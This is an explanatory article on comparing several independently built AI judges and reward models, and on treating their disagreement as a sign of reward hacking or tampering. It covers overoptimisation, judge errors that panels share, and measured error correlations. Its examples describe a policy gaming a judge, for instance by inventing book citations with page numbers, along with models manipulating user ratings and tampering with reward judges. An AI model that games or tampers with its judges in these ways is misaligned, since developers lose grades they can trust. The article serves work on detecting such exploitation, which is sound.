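# Disagreement among independently built AI judges as a sign of tampering or exploitation

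## Learned judges and the case for comparing them

Language models learn partly from grades, often given by a *learned judge*, which is a trained model that scores or accepts another model's output. Developers rely on these judges because even a modest training run can produce close to 100,000 answers, too many for people to read fast enough. But learned judges make mistakes, and a model that trains on a judge's scores tends to drift towards the outputs the judge gets wrong.

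One proposed safeguard is to have a *panel*, meaning two or more separately built judges, score the same output, and to watch for disagreement. If only one judge gives an answer top marks, the answer may exploit a flaw in that judge, or someone may have tampered with the judge. An error that all the judges share produces no disagreement, so how useful the safeguard is depends on how common such errors are.

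### Two kinds of judge

A *reward model* gives a response a numerical score, and it learns to do so from people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number r, and train it until the answers that people picked tend to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. Under it, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

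P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. An 8 from one reward model therefore may not mean the same as an 8 from another, and anyone comparing their scores must first put them on a common scale.

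An *LLM judge* is a language model that a developer prompts or fine-tunes to grade outputs. The prompt contains grading instructions, the question, one or more answers to grade, and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. The model replies with a verdict. A *reference-free judge* is not given a correct answer, so its verdict depends on what the model has learned about what good answers look like.

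LLM judges now supply rewards in training as well as scores in evaluation. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to train models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total of all the positive weights in the rubric. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for mentioning an interaction, and −4 for inventing a dosage. An answer that names the right drug but not the interaction, and invents a dosage, earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge misses the invented dosage, the answer earns 5/8, or 0.625.

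The *policy* is the model whose answers the judge scores, either to train the model or to select among its answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the starting model. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy.

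### How optimisation finds a judge's errors

Suppose a reference-free judge grades answers to history questions from 0 to 10. It is accurate except that it adds five points to any answer that cites a book with a page number, and it cannot check that the book exists. The policy's honest answers contain no page numbers, and their true quality is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6 or 7. One answer in fifty cites an invented book with a page number. Those answers have a true quality of 3, but the judge gives them 8.

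This judge judges 98% of the answers in a random sample correctly, but best-of-n selection does not keep a random sample.

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that at least one has an invented citation | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.55 | 5.45 |
| 5 | 10% | 6.85 | 6.37 |
| 50 | 64% | 7.64 | 4.46 |
| 200 | 98% | 7.98 | 3.07 |

Selection helps with five draws, but with 200 it picks an invented citation almost every time, while the score is higher than ever. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selecting for high scores selects for whatever produces them, and here the quirk produces the highest ones. Reinforcement learning has the same effect, since each reward makes the rare fabrications more common. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of a similar quirk in training real models,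 where weaker judges may pass very long wrong answers as correct and so mislead the model.

Researchers call the lower half of that table *overoptimisation*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They could not afford human labels on the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose and then fell.

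For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy's answers have moved from the original policy's, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

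They also worked out why simple random error cannot explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with higher scores then still raises quality on average, but by less than the scores rise. The fraction of the increase that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise, so the gold score would keep rising. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as the invented citations, where the very highest scores go to a group of answers that the judge gets badly wrong.

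The experiment already compares two judges, a proxy and a gold judge, and the gap between their scores is a disagreement. That disagreement is trustworthy only because the experiment defines the gold judge as correct, and no judge outside the laboratory is correct by definition.

An imperfect judge can still be useful. Plesner and colleagues found that cheap judges often train policies about as well as expensive ones. On a mixed set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as its judge and 0.45 with the small open-weight Gemma 4 26B. Some judges made policies worse, and their accuracy did not always predict this. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with frontier reference judges (an F1 score of about 0.76 for each), but one trained some of the best policies in the study and the other left the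 policy worse than it was before training. Both agreement figures came from a fixed set of answers, which cannot show how a judge behaves once the policy starts to change.

### Exploitation and tampering

The history judge worked as built, but what it had learned was wrong. *Exploitation*, also known as reward hacking, means raising a judge's score through its errors without raising real quality. *Tampering* means interfering with the judge itself, the data that trained it or the evidence it reads. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) was early to make this distinction, using the terms reward gaming and reward tampering. It also listed the parts that a model might interfere with: the feedback, the observations, the code and the memory that holds the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats influencing the feedback that trains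 a reward function as one form of tampering with the function.

The distinction between exploitation and tampering matters mostly because the remedies differ. A more accurate judge is harder to exploit, but accuracy doesn't stop someone who can edit the judge's files. Preventing tampering requires protecting the software, hardware and training data.

The line between tampering and exploitation is not always sharp. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) concerns models that manipulate users into giving better ratings. The paper describes this as closer to exploiting a flaw in the users' feedback than to altering the users, with the caveat that the mathematics allows either description. A panel of judges presents a similar difficulty. If an attacker had slipped examples into the history judge's training data to teach it to favor page numbers,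 its scores would look just like those of a judge that had picked up the preference by accident. Disagreement could point to the suspect judge in both cases, but it could not show an investigator whether the cause was an attack or an accident.

### The argument for a panel

In the history example, a second judge that gives no credit for page numbers would score the fabricated answer 3, while the first judge scores it 8. The five-point gap marks the answer for a closer look. If judges make different mistakes, an output that one judge wrongly scores highly should get lower scores from the others.

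The general argument dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and the members err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Similarly, if three judges err independently and each accepts a bad answer 10% of the time, all three accept the same bad answer 0.1% of the time. When one judge has accepted a bad answer, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two rejects it.

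The case for comparing judges depends on their errors being independent. If half of each judge's errors fell on the same answers, about 5% of bad answers would get past all three judges, fifty times as many as with independent judges, and the judges would agree on those answers. Adding more judges that share these errors would not help. This is a realistic concern, since *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites several studies in which models from different families fail together.

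A second problem with the 10% figure is that an error rate describes a particular set of answers, and optimisation changes the set. The history judge was wrong about 2% of random answers but about 98% of the winners when n was 200. Condorcet's theorem also implies that when voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority worse. It therefore matters which judges' scores the policy can be optimised against. The *training judge* provides the score used as the reward. A *held-out judge* also scores the outputs, but its score plays no part in training or selection, so optimisation can push the policy towards its errors only where the training judge shares them.

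Comparing judges need not be expensive, because several small judges can cost far less than one large one. In Plesner and colleagues' grading test, Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20, though Opus ran under a more expensive protocol.

### Combining scores and watching for dissent

Most people who assemble a panel of judges want more accurate grades. In the best-known early case, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) replaced GPT-4, then the default judge, with three smaller models from three developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions, the panel's verdicts matched human ones with a kappa of 0.763, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The three members averaged 0.736 on their own, and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel also cost a seventh to an eighth as much as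 GPT-4.

The result holds, but more narrowly than the headline suggests. The best single member reached 0.749 on those questions, and on another set Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel, 0.873 against 0.867. Much of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. The judges in these question-answering tests were also given the correct answer, and no policy was being trained against their scores. The study therefore supports averaging over judges for grading, but it did not test whether a panel detects exploitation.

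Panels of this kind are now common. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the diagnoses of ten models on 300 patient records, and the researchers took the mean. The three judges agreed so closely that using the median instead offered no clear advantage. They were also consistently stricter than human experts, which the researchers could not have learned from the judges' agreement and found only by using 300 scores from expert panels.

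The second use of a panel, and the subject here, is to look at disagreement among its members instead of their average. In *Query by committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained a committee of simple learners on the same data and chose the example on which the learners disagreed most as the next to label. In two toy problems, the learners' error fell exponentially with the number of examples chosen this way. Disagreement prompted a request for an outside answer, and an alarm should work the same way. However, Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models in which choosing examples by disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

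Lambert describes an early use of a second judge that is closer to the use discussed here. Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and tracked its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second, which suggested that the policy had begun to learn the first model's peculiarities.

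Some panels fall between the two uses. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries that reject a piece of database code if even one judge dissents.

A panel of judges can be good at scoring answers but bad at detecting exploitation, or the reverse. If three judges score an answer 8, 3 and 4 when its true quality is 5, their average is exactly right even though they disagree widely. If all three give 8 to a fabricated answer worth 3, the average is badly wrong and they don't disagree at all. Afrin and Shihab make the general point that disagreement can be high while the average is sound, and low while shared errors persist. A crude second judge that marks ordinary history answers erratically, but happens to give no credit for page numbers, would make the average grade worse but would still be worth running as a check on invented citations.

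## What disagreement measures and what it misses

### The parts of a score

Disagreement exposed the invented citation in the history example because only one of the two judges had the flaw. Afrin and Shihab describe which kinds of errors make judges disagree and which do not. They first put the judges on a common scale by subtracting each judge's average from its raw scores and dividing by a measure of its spread. They estimate both the average and the spread on answers set aside for the purpose.

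On the common scale, a judge's score for an answer is a sum:

score = true quality + offset + error

True quality doesn't depend on the judge. The *offset* is how much too high or too low a given judge scores all answers to a given prompt. For example, one judge might mark every answer about medieval trade a point too low. The error is the rest of the score, and it varies from answer to answer. The history judge's five extra points for a page number are error, since most answers contain no page number. Error consists of *shared error*, which is the same for every judge on a given answer, and *judge-specific error*, which is particular to one judge.

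Disagreement, D, is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. With J judges, calibrated scores r₁ to r_J and a panel mean R,

D = [(r₁ − R)² + … + (r_J − R)²] / J

Suppose three judges score an answer 9, 4 and 4. The mean is 5.67, the squared distances from it are 11.1, 2.8 and 2.8, and D, their average, is about 5.6. If all three score it 8, D is 0 whether the answer's true quality is 8 or 4.

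Subtracting the mean removes everything the judges have in common. True quality drops out, so a bad answer doesn't have a high D merely for being bad. Shared error drops out too. What is left is judge-specific error and any differences between the judges' offsets. The panel mean treats the errors the other way round, since averaging shrinks the judge-specific part and leaves the shared part whole. If the offsets are equal, shared error has variance C, and each judge's own error is independent with variance U, then

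variance of the panel mean's error = C + U/J

average disagreement = U(J − 1)/J

C does not appear in the second formula. Take two panels of four judges, where every judge has a total error variance of 1. The judges share 0.1 of that variance in the first panel and 0.9 in the second. The average D is 0.675 in the first panel and 0.075 in the second, but the error variance of the mean is 0.325 in the first and 0.925 in the second. The panel with nine times as much disagreement has a much more accurate average. A low typical level of disagreement is therefore not evidence that a panel is accurate, and an alarm has to flag answers whose D is unusual for that panel.

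A high D on one answer shows that at least one judge is wrong about it. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains that if two graders differ on a test, they cannot both be entirely right, but if they agree throughout, they could be all right, all wrong or anything in between. His example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, which GPT-4 and a group of human graders had each marked as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. GPT-4 chose B 18 times and the humans chose it 10 times. Using only totals like these, with no answer key, he showed that at least one grader must have been right less than about 46% of the time on at least one of the three kinds of verdict. The totals don't show which grader it was. Scores of 9, 4 and 4 don't show which judges are wrong either, because one may have fallen for an exploit, or two may have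 missed what was good about the answer.

A constant offset between judges can raise D. If one judge scores every answer to a prompt three points lower than the other two do, an answer that all three otherwise assess perfectly gets scores such as 8, 8 and 5, and a D of 2. Nothing is wrong with that particular answer, and the offset can't change which answer wins because it lowers all the answers' scores equally.

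Differences between prompts can make up most of the variation in a judge's scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. About 74% of the variance in its scores was between prompts, though some of that reflects real differences in how good the answers were. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the possible gain over picking at random.

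Subtracting each judge's average score for the prompt before computing D corrects for offsets, but the average has to come from answers that predate the policy's training. Using the average of current answers works while exploits are rare. If the policy has been trained so long that every answer to a history question cites an invented book, the flawed judge overrates all of them by five points. Its average for the prompt then rises by five, and subtracting that average removes the gap that should have revealed the exploit.

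### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Neither variance nor any more complex statistic of the judges' scores can recover the error they share. The table shows two answers to one prompt, with two possible sets of facts that would produce the same scores.

| | Judges' scores | D | True quality, case 1 | True quality, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Answer Y | 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 5 | 9 |

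In case 1 the judges are exactly right about X and nearly right about Y. In case 2 they all overrate X by 4 points and underrate Y by 3 to 5. The panel picks X both times, which is the right choice in case 1 and a bad mistake in case 2.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises the table. For each answer, choose any number h. Add h to the answer's true quality and subtract h from every judge's error. Each score is a sum that contains both, so no score changes. Anything a developer computes from the scores therefore comes out the same: D, the mean, a majority vote, the correlations between judges, or the output of an anomaly detector that has only the scores to go on. Yet the shared error has changed by h. Since h could have been anything, the scores fit any pattern of shared error equally well. (The h values for a prompt must average zero, because a constant change would belong in the offset.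 In the table they are −4 and +4.)

More data doesn't help, because the same substitution works for a million prompts as well as for one.

Agreement still has some value as evidence. Someone with good reason to think that shared errors are rare on a certain kind of question can reasonably trust a unanimous 8 more than a lone one, but that reason must come from somewhere other than the scores. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, or 4 after the researchers excluded doubtful cases. On those 4 questions, the models had followed the same mistaken convention or rule of thumb.

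Afrin and Shihab allow two ways past the limit, an outside check or an assumption about how errors are structured. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) take the second in *CARE*. They collect scores from 11 to 20 small LLM judges, infer the common factors that would explain how the scores vary together, and treat the strongest factor as quality and the weaker ones as biases, such as a preference for length. This gave lower error than averaging or majority voting on six sets of scored texts. It also made the panel less likely to accept empty answers. Acceptance of a reply consisting only of "Thought process:" fell from 67% under majority voting to zero, and acceptance of "Solution" fell from 56% to 37%.

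The assumption that quality is the strongest common factor is reasonable for ordinary answers but much less safe for answers from a policy in training. Once the policy has found a feature that every judge overrates, its answers may vary more in that feature than in quality, and the method would then label the exploit as quality. Zhao and colleagues recommend using a small set of human-rated answers where the assumption is in doubt.

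The clearest real-data measurement of the error that disagreement misses comes from a neighboring field. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) asked six language models to answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries would, and compared the results with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Zerhoudi estimated the shared error on each question from seven of the countries and subtracted it from the models' figures for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. The correction moved all six models by the same amount, so their disagreement did not change and had given no indication of the third of the error that was removed.

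Disagreement was still useful in that study. It predicted errors in the difference between two countries better than errors in a single country's figure, partly because a shared error cancels out of the difference if it is equal in both countries. A simulated rule that sent the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement to human researchers reduced the share of invalid results among the rest from 63.7% to 54.8%, excluding comparisons too uncertain to settle.

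### What selection does to the error that remains

Picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers that a panel overrates, just as it does with a single judge. Afrin and Shihab put a ceiling on the overrating. If a policy produces K candidate answers and the panel's mean score decides the winner, then the winner's expected overstatement, meaning its panel score minus its true quality, is at most

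√(2v log K)

plus the panel's average offset for the prompt. Here v is the error variance of the panel mean, and the logarithm is natural.

The formula comes from a bound on the tails of the error distribution. If errors are roughly normal, the chance that a given answer's error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v), and the chance that at least one of K answers exceeds t is at most K times that. This bound reaches 1, and so stops being useful, when t falls to √(2v log K). The largest error that a search through K answers should be expected to find is therefore about that size. Because of the logarithm, this ceiling rises slowly, and going from 32 candidates to 1,000 raises it by about 40%.

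Adding judges lowers v, the variance of their average error, but only toward the level set by the error they share. If each judge's error has variance 1 and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then J judges give v = ρ + (1 − ρ)/J, which approaches ρ as J grows. The ceilings for 32 candidates are as follows.

| Judges | Ceiling when ρ = 0.5 | Ceiling when errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
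| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 1.97 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 1.86 | 0 |

An unlimited number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as two independent judges. That correlation is plausible, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers.

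A related ceiling applies to regret, the quality lost by taking the panel's favorite instead of the best candidate. This ceiling is twice as high, because the panel may overrate its favorite and underrate the best candidate at the same time. The offset does not affect regret. Both ceilings are loose in practice. In 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its ceiling, and regret never exceeded 12% of its ceiling.

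In the same model, picking the answer with the highest panel mean has no effect on D when errors are normal and the judge-specific parts are independent, because the average of those parts then carries no information about their spread. A developer could raise K from 2 to 32 and see no change in the average disagreement over winning answers, even as the overstatement grew, so an alarm based on that average would miss the problem. If a single training judge picks the winner instead, the winner tends to be an answer that that judge in particular overrates, and D goes up. This is a good reason to keep some judges out of the reward, even though the mean of all of them would make a better reward.

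The ceiling also depends on the errors having thin tails, which the history judge's errors do not. It makes five-point errors on 2% of answers, so its errors have a variance of 0.49 and an average of 0.1. Putting those numbers into the formula for 200 candidates gives a ceiling of 2.4 on the overstatement, but the true figure, from the table in the last section, is 4.9. The theorem still holds, because it requires v to be large enough to cover the tails, which for this judge means about 3.1. But a developer who measured the variance and used it as v would get a ceiling that is much too low. Afrin and Shihab give the same warning about variance estimates in general.

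*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a single reward model, that the harm from choosing the highest-scoring answer depends on the tail of the error distribution. Gao and colleagues had already worked out that independent normal errors do not make selection backfire. When extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, a very high score eventually carries no information, and the chosen answer is no better than a random one. If errors vary most among the worst answers, the chosen answer can be worse than a random one, even with normal errors, because bad answers then supply most of the extreme scores.

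Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 13 real reward models on five kinds of task. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth by score were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. When choosing among 32 candidate programs, one reward model, Starling-7B, picked a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than a random choice would have. Such failures seem to be uncommon, at least with 32 candidates. More might appear in larger samples, because a flaw confined to the top thousandth of answers has little effect until someone draws about a thousand of them.

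The assumptions are less likely to hold during training than in best-of-K selection. Afrin and Shihab extend their ceiling to searches that use earlier scores to choose what to try next, but only if the panel's errors stay centered on zero, with equally thin tails, at every step. A policy that has learned to produce what the panel overrates breaks that condition. They say their result doesn't cover a policy and its judges changing together.

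### Noise in the outside check

An outside check can reveal errors that the judges share, but only as well as it measures quality. An answer key for arithmetic is nearly perfect, but a human reviewer or a stronger model makes mistakes, which distort the results in a particular way.

Suppose three judges all correctly give an answer 7, and the check mistakenly gives it 4. Measured against the check, every judge appears to be 3 points too high, just as if they shared an error. In general, if the check equals true quality plus noise, subtracting the check from each score subtracts the same noise from every judge's error. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise with variance τ² adds exactly τ² to the apparent error variance of the panel mean. D stays the same, so disagreement can't show that the check is at fault.

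A check that shares the panel's flaws makes the panel look better than it is. If both give credit for invented citations, for example, that error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers then trust their judges too much, whereas random noise in the check would make them too suspicious. Too much trust is the dangerous mistake, and it is a real risk whenever the check is another language model.

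Two checks can remove the effect of random noise. Let *e* be the error of the panel mean on an answer, and let n₁ and n₂ be the mistakes of the two checks. The panel's apparent errors are e − n₁ against one check and e − n₂ against the other. Multiply them:

(e − n₁)(e − n₂) = e² − e·n₁ − e·n₂ + n₁·n₂

If all three errors average zero and are independent of one another, the last three terms average to zero over many answers, leaving the average of e², which is the variance the developer wanted. With only one check, the product would have been (e − n₁)², which contains an n₁² term that does not average to zero.

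In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single check gave estimates of 0.871, 1.121 and 1.626 as its noise increased. Two checks together gave about 0.62 at every noise level. However, the simulation guaranteed that the checks' errors were independent, which may not be true of real checks. If both checks make the same mistakes, the product of their errors, n₁·n₂, no longer averages zero, and noise inflates the estimate again. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing checks that work by different mechanisms, such as a program that verifies answers and a held-out judge.

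They also show how much two learned checks can disagree. They had reward models from two families, Llama and Mistral, rank the same answers. The rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two checks tended to rank the answers in opposite orders. Their regret estimates for the same panel differed accordingly, at 4.0 and 7.3. The open-ended prompts, where developers most need learned judges, had no answer key to show which check was closer to the truth.

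A developer who reduces the results to correlations between pairs of judges can be misled even with a perfect answer key. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that these correlations do not determine how often every member of a group is wrong at once. For example, two panels could each have three judges, each wrong on half the questions. In the first panel, either no judge is wrong on a question or exactly two are, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. In the second, either exactly one judge is wrong or all three are, again with four equally likely combinations. The correlation between any two judges' errors is zero in both panels, but the judges in the first are never all wrong together, while those in the second are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

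Chen tested 67 models on competition math and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while a standard statistical model built from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 17 problems. For a panel of judges, counting unanimous mistakes directly is safer than estimating them from pairwise correlations.

### What the audits found

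Afrin and Shihab tested their account on real but small reward models. The largest of the five judges in the panels had 7 billion parameters, and three were versions of DeBERTa, an older and much smaller type of language model. The models that wrote the answers had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

One audit compared single judges with a panel of four from three families and checked both against a held-out Llama reward model. With 32 candidates per prompt, overstatement of the winning candidate fell from 1.19 with one judge to 0.80 with four for one answer-writing model, and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones by the standard formula for the effective number of judges.

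That last figure is uncertain because the check was itself a learned judge, so its random noise counts as error shared by all four. For the first answer-writing model, the panel mean's measured error variance was 1.09. If 0.5 of that came from noise in the check, the effective number would be 2.0 instead of about 1.6. If the Llama model shared flaws with the panel, the correction would go the other way. The audit also ran only one panel of four, so it could not separate the benefit of having more judges from the merits of the particular judges added.

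A second audit dealt with both problems. It measured quality with answer keys and ran all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges. Every panel scored the same 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, with 120 problems held back for the final test. The full panel of five overstated quality by 0.107 less than the average single judge (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. It also picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

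The audit then compared the plain mean with five other rules, including taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement, weighting judges by how their errors vary together, and the method from *CARE*. None was clearly better at picking correct answers. The plain mean picked a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems, the other rules on 11 to 13, and the best single judge on 9. The model writing the answers was so weak that only 3% of its answers were correct, and only about 44 of the test problems had any correct answer to find. A test this small could easily miss a useful difference between the rules. Still, the results give a developer little reason to prefer a complicated weighting to the mean.

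These audits measured how well panels choose answers, but did not test whether a high D identifies exploited ones. The closest test of disagreement itself was a pilot in which researchers trained one model on the prompts where the judges disagreed most and another on random prompts. Over three pairs of training runs, a held-out judge scored the model trained on high-disagreement prompts 0.023 higher, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This result is too uncertain to show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helped, and the pilot did not test whether disagreement can detect exploits.

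Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a certificate, a guarantee at a stated confidence level that the winner's overstatement stays below some limit. The certificate does not assume normally distributed errors. It compares two answers to the same prompt, so that offsets cancel, and uses two checks, here the answer key and the Llama reward model. With 80 pairs of answers, the certificate was uninformative because the guaranteed limit was no lower than the largest error the scale permits in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of candidates. The typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. That allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

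## How often separately built judges make the same mistake

The four reward models in Afrin and Shihab's first audit carried about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Other researchers have measured shared errors in much larger models, mostly on questions with known answers. Nobody had trained a policy against these models or searched for answers that would fool them, so the results show how often models fail together before optimisation exploits the flaws they share.

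### Error correlation and the effective number of judges

The *error correlation*, r, measures how closely two judges' mistakes coincide. To calculate it, a researcher marks each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then computes the correlation between the two judges' marks. An r of 0 means that knowing whether one judge is wrong on an item doesn't help predict whether the other is, while an r of 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same items.

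Suppose two judges are each wrong on 325 of 1,000 items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 106 items. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.39, both are wrong on about 191, and the chance that one judge is wrong when the other is wrong rises from 33% to 59%.

The average correlation across all pairs in a panel gives the *effective number of judges*, which is how many fully independent judges would carry the same information. If each judge's error has variance 1, the average of k judges has error variance r + (1 − r)/k, as in the last section, and the average of n independent judges has 1/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

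n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey research, where neighbors tend to give similar answers, so surveying them provides less information than surveying the same number of strangers. Nine judges count as nine if r is 0, but if r is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many judges a developer adds. That limit is 5 when r is 0.2 and about 2.6 when r is 0.39.

The effective number measures how precise the panel's average is. An effective number of two does not mean that two of the judges could replace the whole panel, and it does not give the chance that all the judges on the panel are wrong at once.

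### Nine judges and 1,000 sentence pairs

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. Its panel had nine models from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. These pairs can be hard to classify. For example, it is unclear whether "A man is playing guitar on a stage" implies "A man is performing for an audience".

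One hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The 1,000 pairs came in equal numbers from those on which people agreed most, those in between, and those on which they agreed least.

Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

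All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the expected rate of all nine failing together would be less than one pair in 1,000. On 26 of the 51 pairs, the judges' most common wrong answer was "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all the pairs.

Panels of five judges had an average effective number of 1.96, and adding the last four judges raised it by only 0.22. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' output more random left the figure between 2.15 and 2.17. It was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other collections of language puzzles, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. RewardBench is the closest of these tests to what a learned judge does in practice, and shared errors were no rarer there even though the majority vote was 92.7% accurate.

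In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) later gave the same three kinds of language puzzle to 32 newer models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The effective numbers were 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, each lower than the figure for Kohli's nine judges. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, had an effective number of 1.68.

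*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average correlation of 0.21 for a panel of five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, but those judges were right only 63% of the time. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on similar comparisons, but their errors coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would.

| Source | Task | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
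|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Kohli | Better of two responses | 9 | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| Li and colleagues | Sentence pairs | 32 | 0.49* | 1.97 |
| Li and colleagues | Toxic comments | 32 | 0.58* | 1.68 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Better of two responses, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Better of two responses, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |

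*Worked back from the effective number with the formula above.

### Dissent as a detector

None of these figures measures how well dissent identifies the items a particular judge gets wrong. The calculation below is not in Kohli's paper but uses only the published counts for the 1,000 sentence pairs.

Suppose a developer relies on one typical judge from the panel of nine, and an alarm goes off whenever the nine don't all give the same label. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and their label was right on 290 of those (90.9%) and wrong on 29. The alarm goes off on the other 681 pairs. A typical judge is wrong on about 325 pairs, including the 29 unanimous mistakes, so the alarm catches the remaining 296, or about 91% of that judge's mistakes.

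Most of the flags are false alarms. The typical judge is wrong on 296 of the 681 flagged pairs, or about 43%, compared with 32% of all pairs. Choosing 681 pairs at random would have caught 68% of the errors.

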